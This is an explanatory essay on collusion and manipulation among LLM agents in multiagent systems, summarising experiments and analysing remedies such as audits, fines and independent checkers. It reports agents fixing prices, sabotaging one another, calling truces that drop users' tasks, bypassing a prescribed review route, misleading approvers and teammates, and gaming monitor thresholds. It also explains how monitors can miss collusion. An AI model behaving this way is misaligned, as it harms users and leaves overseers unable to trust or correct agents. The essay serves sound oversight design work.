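Collusion is coordination that benefits some or all of the agents at the expense of their principals or third parties.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Fierce competition can also produce identical prices, so a price that stays well above cost is better evidence of collusion.

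Closing private channels is therefore not enough when agents can see what the others do. Telling them not to collude is not enough either. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, the written ban made two copies of GPT-5 Mini collude more, raising their average score from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitoring system lowered the score to 2.07, and it reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. Models from different developers colluded about as much as copies of the same model.

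The threat of a penalty was rarely enough alone, as 81 of the 90 monitored runs received at least one warning or penalty. The researchers' monitor looked for specialisation and dominance, the same two signs that their scale of collusion used, so a pair of firms could have improved its score by spreading production more evenly without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The fall in profits is only partial evidence of more competition, since it includes the fines.

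In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion within teams meant to share one goal, such as allocating software tasks or arranging hospital transfers. They gave two agents a private channel without suggesting any secret purpose, and measured each agent's regret, meaning how much more reward it could have had by changing its own choice. If the pair had less regret than its teammates, it had done better than them, possibly at their expense.

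The private channel increased the pair's advantage for 11 of 19 models. But any increase counted, and random variation would produce one for about half the models. The count is therefore weak evidence that ordinary agents start colluding once they can talk privately. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which may explain the increases better than secrecy does. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose for 15 models.

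The pairs' conversations did not reliably predict their actions. A language model that read the messages detected a clear increase in collusion for only two of the models tested when the pair had no secret instructions. Some pairs planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, so a designer who monitors only messages will wrongly flag some pairs and miss others.

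In the hospital setting, colluding groups that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups made up only of departments. An access rule often creates such a role by putting one agent in charge of something the others need, and the designer should watch that agent most closely.

Agents may also settle a conflict in ways that fail their users. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. In all the models it tested, the copies soon began sabotaging each other's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest, and the two losing agents then gave up on what their users had asked for.

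Only one version could stay in service, so at least two users were going to be disappointed. The problem was that the agents decided which ones. In one case, the agent that proposed the contest expected to win it and looked for a measure that would seem neutral. But in many other truces, the agents repaired the damage and asked a person to intervene, which is what a designer would want. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on these experiments, argues that agents should never be able to decide among themselves whether a user's task is complete. It also notes that the researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents make such agreements in practice.

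Agents can weaken a joint condition without selfish motives. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that when a reviewer was unavailable, agents with separate tasks and no shared reward helped each other outside the prescribed review route in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another.

### Influence on the approver

An agent that depends on someone's approval can also work on the approver. In the file-deletion example, where 60% of deletions are good, an agent that earns 10 for each approval gets 6 on average by asking honestly. If it misleads the engineer into approving everything, it earns 10, and the engineer's average payoff falls from 6 to

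$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2.$$

Withholding payment is a weaker deterrent here than in the two-agent project. There, honest work earned 2, so an agent had something to lose by faking. An agent with a bad proposal earns nothing by being honest about it, so misleading the engineer is worth a try even if it rarely works. Suppose the engineer sees through the attempt with probability $d$ and the agent then pays a fine of $F$. Misleading the engineer stops being worthwhile only if

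$$dF \geq 10(1-d).$$

If the engineer sees through half of the agent's attempts to mislead, the fine must be at least 10 to deter the agent. If the engineer sees through only a tenth, it must be at least 90. The designer could instead pay the agent the same amount whether the engineer says yes or no. This would remove the agent's reason to mislead but give it a reason to send more proposals, so the designer would have to limit their number.

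Training can unintentionally teach a model to influence its approver. If people reward answers that convince them, training reinforces whatever they find convincing, including errors they don't notice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues as showing that training on human feedback can make wrong or misleading answers more persuasive. People are then less likely to catch the errors that the designer relies on them to catch.

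In more recent experiments, Nakamura and colleagues told colluding agents to influence their teammates with one of three tactics: presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority, or offering favours. At least one tactic helped the colluders in nearly every combination of model and communication network. Presenting poor choices as helpful worked most consistently. The other two tactics sometimes backfired, raising the colluders' own regret to as much as 2.8 times its previous level because they all went after the same task. The researchers conclude that false claims work best when they are hard to verify.

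An approver might protect itself by learning which sources to distrust. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the agent could discover the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. When the scout was set to lie more often, accuracy on the route task fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The scout lied at a fixed rate and didn't adapt to the listener, so an agent that learns which lies succeed would be harder to guard against.

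Making an approver more suspicious may also lead it to dismiss the one agent that is right. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was spread among individual members. Groups using most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, while Mythos 5 groups did so about 85% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. An approver therefore does better with a way to check claims than with a general instruction to be sceptical.

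### What the remedies cost and how well they work

Independent checks and enforced penalties have the best evidence behind them. The case for random audits and for approvers with separate interests rests more on theory.

An independent check makes payment depend on the result the designer wants. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, switching to complete tests nearly eliminated exploits. Nakamura and colleagues report that collusion fell significantly when they verified agents' claims, and also when they audited the private channel. The main drawback is that someone has to build a reliable test and run it on every project. This is feasible for code, but much harder for work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

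The check also has to be independent of the agents' mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of all fakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If they are copies of one model and miss the same fakes, they catch only 50%, the same as one reviewer alone. Copies can behave much alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work together independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns that a checker from the same family as the agent can drift along with it until its scores carry no information. Using a different model as the checker makes shared mistakes less likely, but different models can still collude, as the mixed pairs in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market did.

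An approver's interests matter as much as its accuracy. In the software company's project, the engineer shares in the compute allowance and so gains by approving. A separate reviewer on a fixed salary doesn't gain by approving, but has no reason to look closely either. The designer could pay the reviewer for each fake it catches, but the agents might then bribe it to stay silent. Two agents that have faked their work stand to lose 12 between them, so the reward may have to be as high as 12 to rule out every bribe. The designer saves the same amount by not paying the two agents. If the agents can't transfer anything to the reviewer, a much smaller reward is enough, though the designer still has to stop the reviewer from reporting honest work as fake.

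Two experiments support this indirectly. Zhang and Shang's elected allocators favoured themselves. Paliskara and colleagues added leaders who had no jobs of their own, and these leaders improved the teams' results. A separate role is of little use if it carries no power. When Anthropic's researchers asked groups of agents to build a game, naming one agent as chief executive in the prompt made little difference to how they worked or to the quality of the game.

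Random audits cost less than checking everything. If a full check of the two-agent project costs 3 and always detects fakes, checking half the projects costs 1.5 per project. With a fine of 24, the designer has to check only a tenth, at a cost of 0.3. Real audits make mistakes, however. Suppose the designer audits a fraction $a$ of projects, and an audit fails faked work with probability $d$ and honest work with probability $f$. Honest work beats faking if

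$$a(6+F)(d-f) \geq 3.$$

Honest agents lose $a(6+F)f$ on average to false alarms, and they will stop working if this exceeds the 2 they would otherwise keep. Deterring fakes while keeping honest agents working is possible only if $d$ is at least 2.5 times $f$. An audit that fails 90% of fakes and 10% of honest work is accurate enough. If an audit fails 60% of fakes and 40% of honest work, any penalty large enough to deter faking also makes honest work unprofitable.

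Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, put numbers on the cost of several remedies in a simulation. They gave each interaction a probability of being harmful and averaged it over the interactions that went ahead. Welfare is a total of what the agents gained. The table shows what happened when they changed one rule at a time:

| Rule | Change | Average probability of harm | Welfare |
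|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | From none to half of interactions | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Tax on interactions | From 0% to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Freezing harmful agents | Limit lowered from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
| Charging agents for harm | From nothing to the full rate | 0.315 to 0.315 | 262 to −68 |

Audits, taxes and harm charges all failed to reduce harm, but the agents in these runs followed fixed scripts and couldn't change their behavior in response. The table therefore shows how much welfare is lost when these remedies deter nobody, which was little for audits and a lot for taxes. Freezing reduced harm because it is an enforced limit, which works even on agents that ignore their payoffs. The limit has to be set carefully, since lowering it further to 0.20 cut welfare to 38 and raised the probability of harm to 0.335.

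Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules, compared with no rules, lowered welfare by 40% without reducing harm. But the simulation with strict rules also had an adversarial agent, an extra opportunistic agent and different payoffs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

The collapse in welfare under harm charges is partly an accounting effect. Harm to third parties doesn't appear in the agents' payoffs until they are charged for it, so the starting welfare figure of 262 leaves it out. At the full rate, both parties to an interaction appear to be charged for the whole harm, which counts it twice. At half that rate, where the two charges together equal the harm, welfare is 97. In a companion simulation with harm charges, letting the threshold for accepting an interaction adapt reduced harm by 34% and raised welfare by 137% compared with a fixed threshold.

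The fines in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study are better evidence that penalties can protect third parties, because they applied to language models that could change their behavior. The monitor in that market only had to count each firm's output. Charging agents for the harm they cause requires estimating it, and if the estimate is too low, they still have a reason to cause harm.

The form of the penalty affects how easily agents can game it. Aiersilan and Savitt simulated agents that deliberately stayed just below the limit at which the system would freeze them. These runs had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, at 355, but the probability of harm was 0.353, versus 0.300 in the scenario without rules. A charge that rises steadily with the estimated harm has no threshold for agents to stay below, though they can still gain by making the estimate lower than it should be.
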